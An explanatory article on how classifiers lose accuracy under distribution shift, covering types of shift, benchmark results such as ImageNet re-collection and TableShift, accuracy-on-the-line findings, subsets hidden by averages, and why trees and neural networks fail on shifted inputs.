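# Out-of-distribution robustness of classifiers and synthetic shifted test data

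## What is distribution shift, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model that tested well can start to make more mistakes when a hospital replaces its scanners or a lender moves into a new region, even though nobody has changed the model. Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to stay accurate through such changes. The problem affects all kinds of classifiers, including safety classifiers, which label the prompts or outputs of an AI system as harmful or harmless.

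### What training and testing measure

A classifier is a function from a set of features, X, to a label, Y. A spam filter's features might be the length of a message and the counts of certain words, and its label is "spam" or "legitimate". Training adjusts the function until it makes few errors on a collection of labelled examples. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes this as minimising the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. The hope is that this also minimises the risk, which is the average loss over the whole population that supplied those examples and does not include losses on any other population.

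The same chapter gives a first-hand example of what can follow. A startup was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. Age is a shortcut feature here because it predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

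The usual test sets aside a random part of the data before training and scores the finished model on it. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it would not have caught the startup's error, because the set-aside samples would have come from the same patients and the same students. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) explain in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* that the average score on a test sample is an unbiased estimate of true performance, and converges on it as the sample grows, but only for the distribution that the sample came from. More test rows from the same distribution make the estimate more precise, but they don't measure performance on any other distribution. A random split tests the model only on in-distribution (ID) rows, which come from the training distribution, and not on out-of-distribution (OOD) rows, which come from a different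 one.

A random split is sometimes the right test. *Beyond IID* (2026) contrasts two analysts of transaction records. The first wants predictions for transactions from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random split suits her, and a split by date would understate her model's performance. The second must predict future transactions, and a random split would overstate the performance of any model that exploits information leaking across time. A random split requires training and test rows to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution.

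A random split can greatly overstate how well a classifier performs under distribution shift. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained classifiers to recognise locations in a mine from the magnetic field recorded by a smartphone. On matched configurations, precision was 0.14 higher with a random split than on a phone absent from training, and 0.41 higher than on a person absent from training. Part of the difference is due to leakage, since the recordings consist of overlapping time windows and a random split puts near-copies of the same moment in both the training and test sets. Platte and colleagues therefore treat the random-split score only as an upper bound.

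### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and label. It factors in two equivalent ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(X) describes how often each combination of features occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is given those features. P(Y) gives the proportion of each class, and P(X|Y) describes how the features are distributed within each class. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of these four distributions change and which stay the same.

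Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. The textbook example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. A drawn cat is still a cat, so the correct labelling rule has not changed, but the model learned that rule only from photographs. González and colleagues also count a damaged sensor as covariate shift. That holds only if a given reading still implies the same class probabilities as before, which is not true of a thermometer that has started to read two degrees high.

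Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms stay the same. Assuming that P(X|Y) is fixed is natural when the label causes the features, as diseases cause symptoms. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) associates covariate shift, by contrast, with problems in which the features cause the label.

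Label shift usually changes P(Y|X), even though what counts as spam stays the same. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a filter learns from mail that is half spam, and a message has features that are four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Its probability of being spam is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If only 10% of live mail is spam, the probability falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%, so classifying such a message as spam is now wrong more often than right. *Machine Learning Q and AI* (Raschka, 2024) uses the same change from 50% to 10% spam as an example but mistakenly defines label shift with P(Y|X) held fixed. P(Y|X) stays fixed under label shift only in special cases, such as when the features determine the label completely.

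Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Americans in different regions have different names for the same soft drink, so a model that learned the usual name in one region will mislabel the drink in another. An organisation can also change the definition of a class, for example by raising the score above which it counts a case as positive. In the extreme case, every label flips while the inputs stay the same. Nobody could detect this from the inputs, and no learning method could prepare for it, so all work on robustness assumes some relation between the old and new distributions.

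These three types are idealised. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) say in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* that almost every real shift mixes all three in unknown proportions. The terminology also varies. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "class-prior change", and many writers say "drift" instead of "shift".

### The shift gap

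The shift gap is a model's ID performance minus its OOD performance on the same metric, so a positive gap means that the model does worse out of distribution. (Gardner and colleagues subtract the other way round, and their gaps are negative where the model loses accuracy.)

A gap can open without any change in how the model treats any kind of case. Take invented numbers: a classifier is right on 95% of cases from group A and on 70% of cases from group B. If the test data are 90% group A and 10% group B, its accuracy is

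0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%.

Now the population in use becomes 30% group A and 70% group B:

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%.

The shift gap is 15 percentage points, although the model and the groups themselves are unchanged. Accuracy falls by 2.5 points for every ten percentage points of the population that move from group A to group B. The model was already weak on group B, but the 90/10 test gave that group too little weight to reveal it. A shift towards group A would have made the gap negative, and the model would have appeared to improve.

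*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern as sub-population shift, in which each group's distribution stays the same and only its share of the mixture changes. Which of the three types it belongs to depends on the model's input features. If the features record group membership, a change of mix is covariate shift. If they do not, and the same features imply different label probabilities in the two groups, there is concept shift as well, because P(Y|X) is an average over the groups that depends on their proportions.

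Class balance has a similar effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a spam filter catches 90% of spam and passes 99% of legitimate mail. Under label shift both rates stay the same, because each class looks as it did before. If half the mail is spam, accuracy is 94.5% and about 99% of blocked messages are spam. If 10% is spam, accuracy rises to 98.1%, but the share of blocked messages that are spam falls to about 91%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that a monitor watching accuracy or the error rate can therefore raise an alarm over a change in class balance alone. A shift gap should be reported with its metric, but even then it does not show which part of the distribution changed.

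### Trees and neural networks

Much of the evidence on shift in tabular data (one row per case, one column per feature) concerns two families of model.

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, for example by checking whether a message has more than 200 words and then whether it has more than two links. These checks lead to a leaf, and the tree outputs the mix of classes among the training rows that reached that leaf. To grow the tree, the algorithm searches for the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, splits the rows there, and repeats the search within each part until a stopping rule ends it. The finished tree divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and makes the same prediction for every input in a box.

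A single tree is unstable because changing a few training rows can change its first split and everything below it. A tree ensemble combines many trees. A random forest grows each tree on a random resample of the rows, lets each split choose from only a random subset of the features, and averages the results. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are widely used boosting programs, and in 2023 Gardner and colleagues still described such methods as state of the art on many tabular tasks.

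A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer converts its sums into class probabilities. Training usually starts from random weights, then adjusts every weight slightly after each small batch of examples to lower the loss. The simplest version, the multilayer perceptron, connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next. Its output normally varies continuously with the features, whereas a tree's output jumps at thresholds and stays flat between them.

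### Marginal distributions and rank correlation

The marginal distribution of a feature is the distribution of that column alone, such as how often each age occurs in a customer file, regardless of income. Shuffling the age column doesn't change its marginal distribution, but it destroys the column's relationship with every other column.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises one such connection. Replace each value by its rank in its own column, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest, and let d be the difference between a row's two ranks. For data without ties,

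ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 when the two columns always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. If there are ties, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the ranks replaces the formula. Converting incomes to logarithms doesn't change the result, because only their order matters.

Here are two invented files on the same five ages, with incomes in thousands.

| Age | Income, file 1 | Income, file 2 |
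|---|---|---|
| 22 | 24 | 24 |
| 31 | 18 | 18 |
| 40 | 45 | 30 |
| 58 | 30 | 52 |
| 63 | 52 | 45 |

In file 1 the income ranks are 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, and in file 2 they are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 4 in both files, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 in each. The files have identical marginals and the same rank correlation, but the 40-year-old earns 50% more in file 1 than in file 2, and the highest earner is a different person. Even when two variables are strongly related, ρ may be close to zero, as it may be for age and accidents if the young and the old have high accident rates and the middle-aged have low ones.

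### Accuracy, detection and attack

Staying accurate under shift is easy to confuse with detecting a shift. Detection tests whether two samples of inputs differ, and it needs no labels for the task itself. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) trained a classifier to tell the training pool from the official test images in a benchmark of children's chest radiographs. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.697, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation; with the partition labels shuffled, it reached 0.503. The two sets of images do differ, but the AUC does not measure how many diagnoses would be wrong. Inputs can change noticeably while the model stays accurate, and in the flipped-label case above, accuracy collapses even though the inputs do not change at all.

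Resisting an adversary is also a different task from handling distribution shift. Accuracy under shift is an average over a distribution, even if an unfamiliar one, whereas an attacker looks for a particular input that fails. A spam filter that errs on one message in a thousand scores well on a random sample, but a spammer who finds that message can send it a million times. The two tasks overlap here, because the copies themselves shift the distribution of the filter's inputs. But good average accuracy on cartoons or on data from a new phone is no evidence that a classifier can resist someone searching for its mistakes.

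Measuring accuracy under shift requires labelled data from the shifted distribution, which may not be available before deployment. Van Breugel and colleagues use synthetic test sets, in which they change the marginal distribution of a chosen feature and generate the other columns to match. A rank-preserving test set instead keeps every marginal and every pairwise rank correlation of the real data, for instance by using a copula (a model of dependence separate from the marginals), while allowing other structure to change. A fall in accuracy may then reveal that a classifier relies on that other structure.

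## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on real shifted data?

Some benchmarks include labelled data from both a training distribution and a real shifted one, so researchers can measure the drop in accuracy directly. On these benchmarks, classifiers lose from about one percentage point of accuracy to more than thirty. Models that score better in distribution usually score better out of distribution too, but they score worse on some large sets of out-of-distribution examples.

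### A second test set for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and for about a decade researchers compared image classifiers by their accuracy on its validation images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by repeating the original procedure. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, the source of the originals, and used only uploads from a similar period. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The team then sampled ten images per class to match the distribution of selection frequencies in the original set, and removed mislabelled images by hand.

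Models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new images. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about one point either way. The ranking hardly moved: the model in first place dropped to third, the model in fourth place rose to first, and the one in 21st place stayed there. A straight line summarises the results well:

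new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%.

The slope was above 1 on ImageNet and 1.69 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes for which the team also collected new test images. A slope above 1 means that gains on the original test images came with larger gains on the new ones. Researchers had tuned models against the original images for years, and if later models had improved only on those images, the slope would have been below 1. The slope would not reveal a drop in accuracy that was the same for all models.

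Recht and colleagues suspected instead that their images were slightly harder, and they showed that accuracy depended strongly on the sampling rule. When they took the ten images with the highest selection frequency in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. When they matched the original set's selection frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. Both new sets came from the same candidate pool and had correct labels.

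In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to the matching step. A selection frequency from ten workers is a noisy estimate, and the Flickr pool contains many poor images. A Flickr image that eight of ten workers selected is therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to be a mediocre image that scored high by chance. In their simplified model, matching on selection frequencies from n workers produces a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool, where α and β describe the spread of frequencies in that pool. With the illustrative values α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the new set would be no better than the unfiltered pool.

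Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. Anzaku (2024), in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, relays another possible cause, that the two sets differ in the mix of images that fit more than one label. ImageNet models lose accuracy on slightly harder photographs, and most of the 2019 drop reflects a difference in difficulty that the collectors had tried to remove.

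### Fifteen tabular tasks

The main reference for tabular data is TableShift, a 2023 benchmark by Gardner and colleagues. It has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from public data. In each task, one variable separates the training population from the shifted one. In the Voting task, for example, the shifted rows come from the South and the training rows come from the rest of the United States.

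Gardner and colleagues tuned each method for 100 trials using only ID data, then measured its accuracy on unseen rows from both populations. The table shows the shift gap for the tuned XGBoost or LightGBM boosted-tree model, whichever had higher validation accuracy.

| What the model predicts | What differs out of distribution | Shift gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct (ASSISTments) | School | 34.5 |
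| Repayment of a home-equity credit line (HELOC) | Outside estimate of risk | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance coverage | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Low degree-completion rate at a college | Type of institution | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
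| High blood lead in a child (Childhood Lead) | Poverty level | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| Hypertension over age 50 | Body-mass category | 4.4 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | Insurance type | 3.4 |
| Voting in a presidential election (Voting) | Region | 2.6 |
| Receipt of food stamps | Region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | Education level | 1.3 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

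The median gap is 5.1 points and the mean is 8.4. Neither figure estimates what a typical tabular model loses, because Gardner and colleagues admitted a task only if well-tuned baselines showed a statistically significant gap on it. (The Voting gap looks doubtful even so, at 1.6 times its standard error.)

The 19 methods in the comparison include three boosting programs, a multilayer perceptron and five newer neural networks designed for tabular data. The rest are training methods meant to improve robustness. None of them consistently beat the boosted trees out of distribution. The robustness methods tended to have smaller shift gaps, but mainly because they lowered ID accuracy. A small gap alone is therefore not a good reason to choose a model, since a model can have one by being equally inaccurate on both populations.

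Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Some of this correlation must come from differences in task difficulty, because a task that is easy in one population tends to be easy in the other. A pooled correlation could be high even if, within each task, models with higher ID accuracy were no more accurate OOD.

The gap tended to be larger where the label distribution changed more (correlation 0.71). Together, ID accuracy and that change accounted for more than 99% of the variance in OOD accuracy. The four tasks with the largest label shift are also the top four in the table, so the result depends heavily on them. Part of the link is arithmetic, as in the earlier spam-filter example, where accuracy moved with class balance alone. But the methods designed for label shift did not close the gaps, and they often lowered accuracy in both populations. A large change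 in class balance may be a sign that two populations differ in many other ways.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on interpretable additive models, notes that few studies have rigorously tested established tabular algorithms under controlled shifts.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are newer and now compete with boosted trees. They are neural networks pre-trained on many tables, real or artificial. To classify new rows, such a model takes the labelled training rows as context and predicts the new rows' classes without changing its weights.

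*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift tasks: HELOC, Childhood Lead and Voting. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The reported shift gaps were between 0.003 and 0.060, with the largest on Childhood Lead and the smallest on Voting.

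These gaps in ROC-AUC are much smaller than the 22.6 points of accuracy that a boosted tree lost on HELOC, but the two metrics are not comparable. ROC-AUC compares positive cases with negative ones, so it depends on how the features are distributed within each class and not on how common each class is. Pure label shift would leave it unchanged but could greatly reduce accuracy. Loza and colleagues treat HELOC as their label-shift task, yet any real loss of ROC-AUC there must have some other cause. HELOC also has only 278 ID test rows, which at a ROC-AUC of 0.72 gives a standard error of about 0.03 even if the two classes are equally common. Rerunning a model with new random seeds on the same test rows doesn't reduce that error.

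Loza and colleagues also contradict themselves. They write that every model in the scatter plots falls below the diagonal on which ID and OOD scores are equal, but their comparison of pre-training methods includes negative gaps, which belong above that diagonal. They class Google's TabFM with the models pre-trained on real data, but say it was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic tables. They call label shift the most relevant kind of shift, although the models' scores fell most on Childhood Lead, their example of a socioeconomic shift.

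Misplacing TabFM matters because one of the study's main results compares average gaps by type of pre-training data: about 0.019 for real data, 0.015 for a mixture and 0.012 for synthetic data. The "mixture" group contains only one model, Mitra, and two models in the other groups have no Voting results, so the averages don't cover the same tasks. These problems make the ordering weak evidence about which type of data is better. The study does suggest that pre-training on many tables does not make a model immune to shift. It includes no boosted trees, so it cannot show whether foundation models lose more or less than boosted trees do.

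*Beyond IID* compares the two families more broadly, on 142 datasets with 11 models. It uses random splits, splits by date, and grouped splits, which keep whole entities such as hospitals out of the training data. Foundation models were competitive or better on tables with up to 100,000 training rows, but fell behind tuned trees and conventional networks on larger tables and on grouped splits. Large size and grouped splits were the only dataset properties that significantly predicted a poor rank for the best foundation model. Several of the authors built foundation models that the benchmark tests, so they had no incentive to find these weaknesses. However, their checks suggest that the way they prepared grouped data put one of the models, TabPFN-2.6, at a disadvantage.

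The benchmark mainly reports model rankings rather than shift gaps, but its results show that the stable rankings seen on ImageNet are not a general rule. For two grouped datasets, chosen as examples, the team replaced the grouped split with a random one and compared the model rankings under the two splits. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.49 for one dataset and 0.60 for the other. About a quarter of the pairs therefore changed order on the first dataset and a fifth on the second.

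### The line between ID and OOD accuracy

Stable rankings are still common, at least for images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. For each pair of distributions they plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. The points often fell close to a straight line, especially after a probit transformation of both axes:

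Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, is called the probit and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. For example, if a = 1 and b = −0.4 (invented values), a model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.84, which falls to 0.44, or 67% OOD accuracy. A model with 95% ID accuracy falls from 1.64 to 1.24, or 89% OOD accuracy. Both models are on the same line, although the first loses 13 percentage points and the second only 6.

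The linear fit had an R² of 0.996 across 219 models for ImageNet and its re-collected test set, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same distribution moved the model along the line. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, with an R² of 0.88 for models pre-trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for models trained from scratch.

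A simple model by Recht and colleagues shows how such a line could arise. Give each classifier a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − t). If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the classifier's accuracy works out as

accuracy = Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1)).

The probit of the accuracy is then a linear function of s. This holds for both test sets, each with its own m and v, so the probit of the accuracy on one test set is a linear function of the probit on the other. The derivation requires that a single number describe each image's difficulty for every classifier, so it fails if some images are hard for the better classifiers and easy for the worse ones.

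The line also gives a fairer way to compare models than the shift gap does. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, consider one model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data, but only slightly, given how much better it was to begin with. They define effective robustness as

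effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy),

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for ordinary models with that ID accuracy. (They fit the line after a logit transformation, which has nearly the same shape as the probit.) In the invented example above, a model with 80% ID accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of about 3 points. The 95% model has none, despite its smaller gap.

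Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to improve robustness. Few were noticeably more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on the standard test set predicted. The main exceptions were trained on much more data, but even these gained little on the re-collected test set. The best example they give beat the prediction by 2.1 points, and a network trained on 300 million images fell 0.2 points below it. They count a technique as useful only if it also raises OOD accuracy itself, because a technique can increase effective robustness, the margin over the prediction, while making a model less accurate on both test sets.

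### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found some shifts where a linear fit on in-distribution (ID) accuracy did not reliably predict accuracy on the shifted data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on microscope slides of tissue from a hospital absent from training. The linear fit was also poor on CIFAR-10 test images with independent random noise added to every pixel, where R² was 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

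They had a theoretical reason to try this. For linear classifiers on normally distributed data, they proved that the line holds approximately if the spread within each class only grows or shrinks by a constant factor and the class means shift in a random direction independent of the classifier. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of features. The result no longer applies if the covariance changes shape or if someone chooses the direction of the shift based on the models.

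Higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy can even go with lower out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They flipped some of the labels at random and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. The networks trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. With few flipped labels, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy, but with many flipped labels they had lower OOD accuracy.

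The same reversal appeared in more than 400 networks trained on satellite images with 50% label noise and an artificial link between region and label. It disappeared when the labels were clean, even though this shortcut remained, and when the networks did not fit every noisy label. In these experiments, the reversal occurred only when there was a shortcut and the networks had memorised the label errors.

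Sanyal and colleagues support this with a theorem about linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict from the sign of the total. They divide the features into signal, which determines the label, and nuisance, which is irrelevant to it, and let the shift move only the nuisance features. Let k be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, with weights between τ and M in size. Let γ measure how strongly the shift pushes against those weights on average, σ the spread of the shift, and C the highest total that any case receives. If C is no greater than kτγ, a case that the classifier had labelled positive changes sign with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

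Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²).

In an invented example, all weights are 0.1, γ is 0.5, and σ and C are both 1. With 20 nuisance features, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. It rises to 71% with 40 features and above 99.9% with 100. Many small weights on irrelevant features can therefore make a classifier fail out of distribution.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the OOD error of one classifier, which does not by itself prove that OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. For that to happen, classifiers with higher ID accuracy must also use more nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues saw this in simulations with noisy labels, where more training data raised ID accuracy but also added wrong labels to memorise, and the classifiers put weight on more nuisance features. The theorem also assumes that the shift is in a direction that opposes the classifier's weights, whereas Miller and colleagues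 assume a direction unrelated to them. Which result applies to a given real shift depends largely on which assumption is closer to it.

### Subsets that the average hides

Even where the line holds for a whole test set, it may not hold for every group in it. In tabular data, averages can hide much lower scores for some groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports scores for the foundation model TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Applying the model to a different state lowered its mean score only from 79.6 to 78.2. But even within the home state, the worst-scoring group averaged 66.8, almost 13 points below the mean. The paper's adaptation method raised the worst-group score in a new state from 64.2 to 68.3, while the mean barely changed.

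Finding such groups normally requires someone to name them first. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for them without any group labels. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same ID data, and a table that records which model classifies which OOD example correctly. It then searches for a subset of a chosen size S on which OOD accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy across the models. Trying every subset is impossible, so each example gets a weight between 0 and 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise

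correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − sum of weights)².

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. Both accuracies enter the correlation after a probit transformation.

On 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from training, the correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.86. OODSelect found a subset of 55,000 of these images, about 77%, on which the correlation was −0.60. For labeling online comments as toxic or not, nearly half the OOD examples formed a subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. For object recognition in sketches, the largest such subset was only 6% of the OOD examples.

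Most examples can show the opposite correlation to the overall trend, because a correlation reflects how consistently models differ, not by how much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has lower ID accuracy than model B. On three-quarters of the OOD examples A scores 72% and B 70%, and on the remaining quarter A scores 50% and B 80%. Overall, A scores 66.5% and B 72.5%, so B is clearly better even though it is slightly worse on most of the data. A hospital therefore can't use a correlation of −0.60 to work out how many extra mistakes the better ID model would make on those X-rays.

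OODSelect searches for subsets with negative correlations, so Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against an artifact of the search by choosing each subset with one set of models and computing the correlation on others. The correlation stayed negative even when the two sets contained different families of network, though its strength changed. It was positive in random subsets and near zero in subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples, so neither chance nor general difficulty explains the reversal. Class balance does not explain it in the X-ray case either, where 39% of the selected images showed no disease, against 38% of all images.

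This check used new models but the same X-rays that were used to find the reversal, so it doesn't show how common such cases would be among new patients, or how to recognise them in advance. A stronger test would use half the images to derive a rule for which images belong to the group, then apply it to the other half.

The selection also doesn't establish why the reversals occur. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to shortcut features, but a more accurate model may simply place its decision boundary differently, correcting many borderline errors while introducing a few new ones. Selecting the examples with new errors would produce a negative correlation even without shortcuts. Running the same search on ID test data would show how large a reversing subset can be when there is no shift.

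Selection therefore only slightly weakens the claim that these test sets contain large groups of examples on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. It does more to weaken estimates of how often this happens in use and inferences about why. Salaudeen and colleagues write in one version of their abstract that the positive correlation "is often" an artifact of aggregation, and in the conference proceedings that it "can be" one.

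## Why do tree ensembles and neural networks fail on shifted inputs?

Some failures under shift come from the training data and affect any classifier that learns that data well. Others depend on how a particular kind of model behaves in parts of the input space with no training rows. Tree ensembles and neural networks behave differently there, and which does better depends on the shift.

### Shortcut features

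The startup's blood test failed because age predicted the disease in its samples. An example with invented numbers shows why careful training does not prevent this. Suppose half of all cases are positive and a classifier has two yes-or-no features, which are independent of each other once the label is known. One, the shortcut feature, agrees with the label 95% of the time in training but only 20% in use. The other, the stable feature, agrees 80% of the time in both.

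When the two features disagree in training, the shortcut is right about 83% of the time (odds of 0.95 × 0.20 to 0.05 × 0.80), so the most accurate rule on the training distribution is to always follow the shortcut.

| Rule | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut feature | 95% | 20% |
| Follow the stable feature | 80% | 80% |

The shortcut rule scores 15 points higher than the stable feature on an ID test, and more training rows from the same distribution only make a model more certain to choose it. The type of model makes no difference here. A tree would split on the shortcut first, and a later split on the stable feature would not change the majority class in any leaf. A network would give the shortcut about twice the weight of the stable feature (ln 19 = 2.9 against ln 4 = 1.4), so it would make the same predictions as the tree.

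The model's confidence is also misleading. In training, when both features indicate the same class, that class is correct 98.7% of the time. In use, the features agree on 32% of cases, and the class they indicate is correct in only half of those, which is an example of concept shift.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) argues that many of deep learning's problems result from learning such shortcuts. It describes related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggests that shortcut learning may be common to artificial and biological learners.

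### Underspecification

If the shortcut agreed with the label in 80% of training examples instead of 95%, following either feature would give 80% ID accuracy, but OOD accuracy would be 20% for the shortcut and 80% for the other feature. The training data in the original example favored the shortcut. Here they favor neither rule, and an ID accuracy test cannot distinguish the two, however large it is. This is usually called underspecification, after *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). Which rule a model learns can then depend on details unrelated to the task, such as a network's random initial weights or how a tree-building program breaks ties between equally good splits.

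Underspecification is unavoidable outside the range of the data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states that infinitely many processes can agree to within a given tolerance on any finite training window and disagree arbitrarily outside it. In its example, a degree-nine polynomial differs from the sine function by less than 0.01 between −π and π, so slightly noisy data from that range could have come from either. At 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9, and at 3π the polynomial is close to 800. A model's predictions outside the training window therefore depend on assumptions built into the model, its features and its training.

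### Values beyond the training range

Decision trees usually choose their thresholds from the midpoints between training values, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes, so no threshold can lie beyond the largest training value. Any larger value therefore reaches the same leaf as the largest training value would. Adding or averaging trees does not change this. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that both random forests and boosted trees return the value they learned at the edge of the data.

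A tree ensemble's prediction becomes constant past the last split on an input, which can be inside the training range. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) used a random forest to predict the radii of planets, then varied one input at a time. For one planet, the predicted radius was the same for every stellar temperature below 4,500 kelvin, including temperatures outside the training range.

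When the target is a number, a random forest also cannot predict a value outside the range of its training outcomes, because its prediction is an average of them. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) reports this extrapolation problem in forecasting corn yields, where some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. The limit is harmless for a classifier, since class probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1 anyway, but a classifier goes wrong when the correct class changes somewhere beyond the last split.

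Suppose the correct answer is yes when x2 exceeds x1 and no otherwise, and both features are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the training data. At x1 = 15, x2 = 12, the correct answer is no. A tree treats both values as about 10, so this case lands in the corner leaf, which the true boundary crosses. The case x1 = 12, x2 = 15 lands in the same leaf, but its correct answer is yes. The tree makes the same prediction for both cases, so it gets one of them wrong. Where both features exceed 10, it is right only half the time on cases spread evenly on both sides of the boundary.

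If the training data had covered x2 up to 20 but x1 only up to 10, a well-fitted tree would be wrong at (15, 12), because it would in effect compare 12 with 10. A model that learned the difference x2 − x1 would get −3 and correctly answer no.

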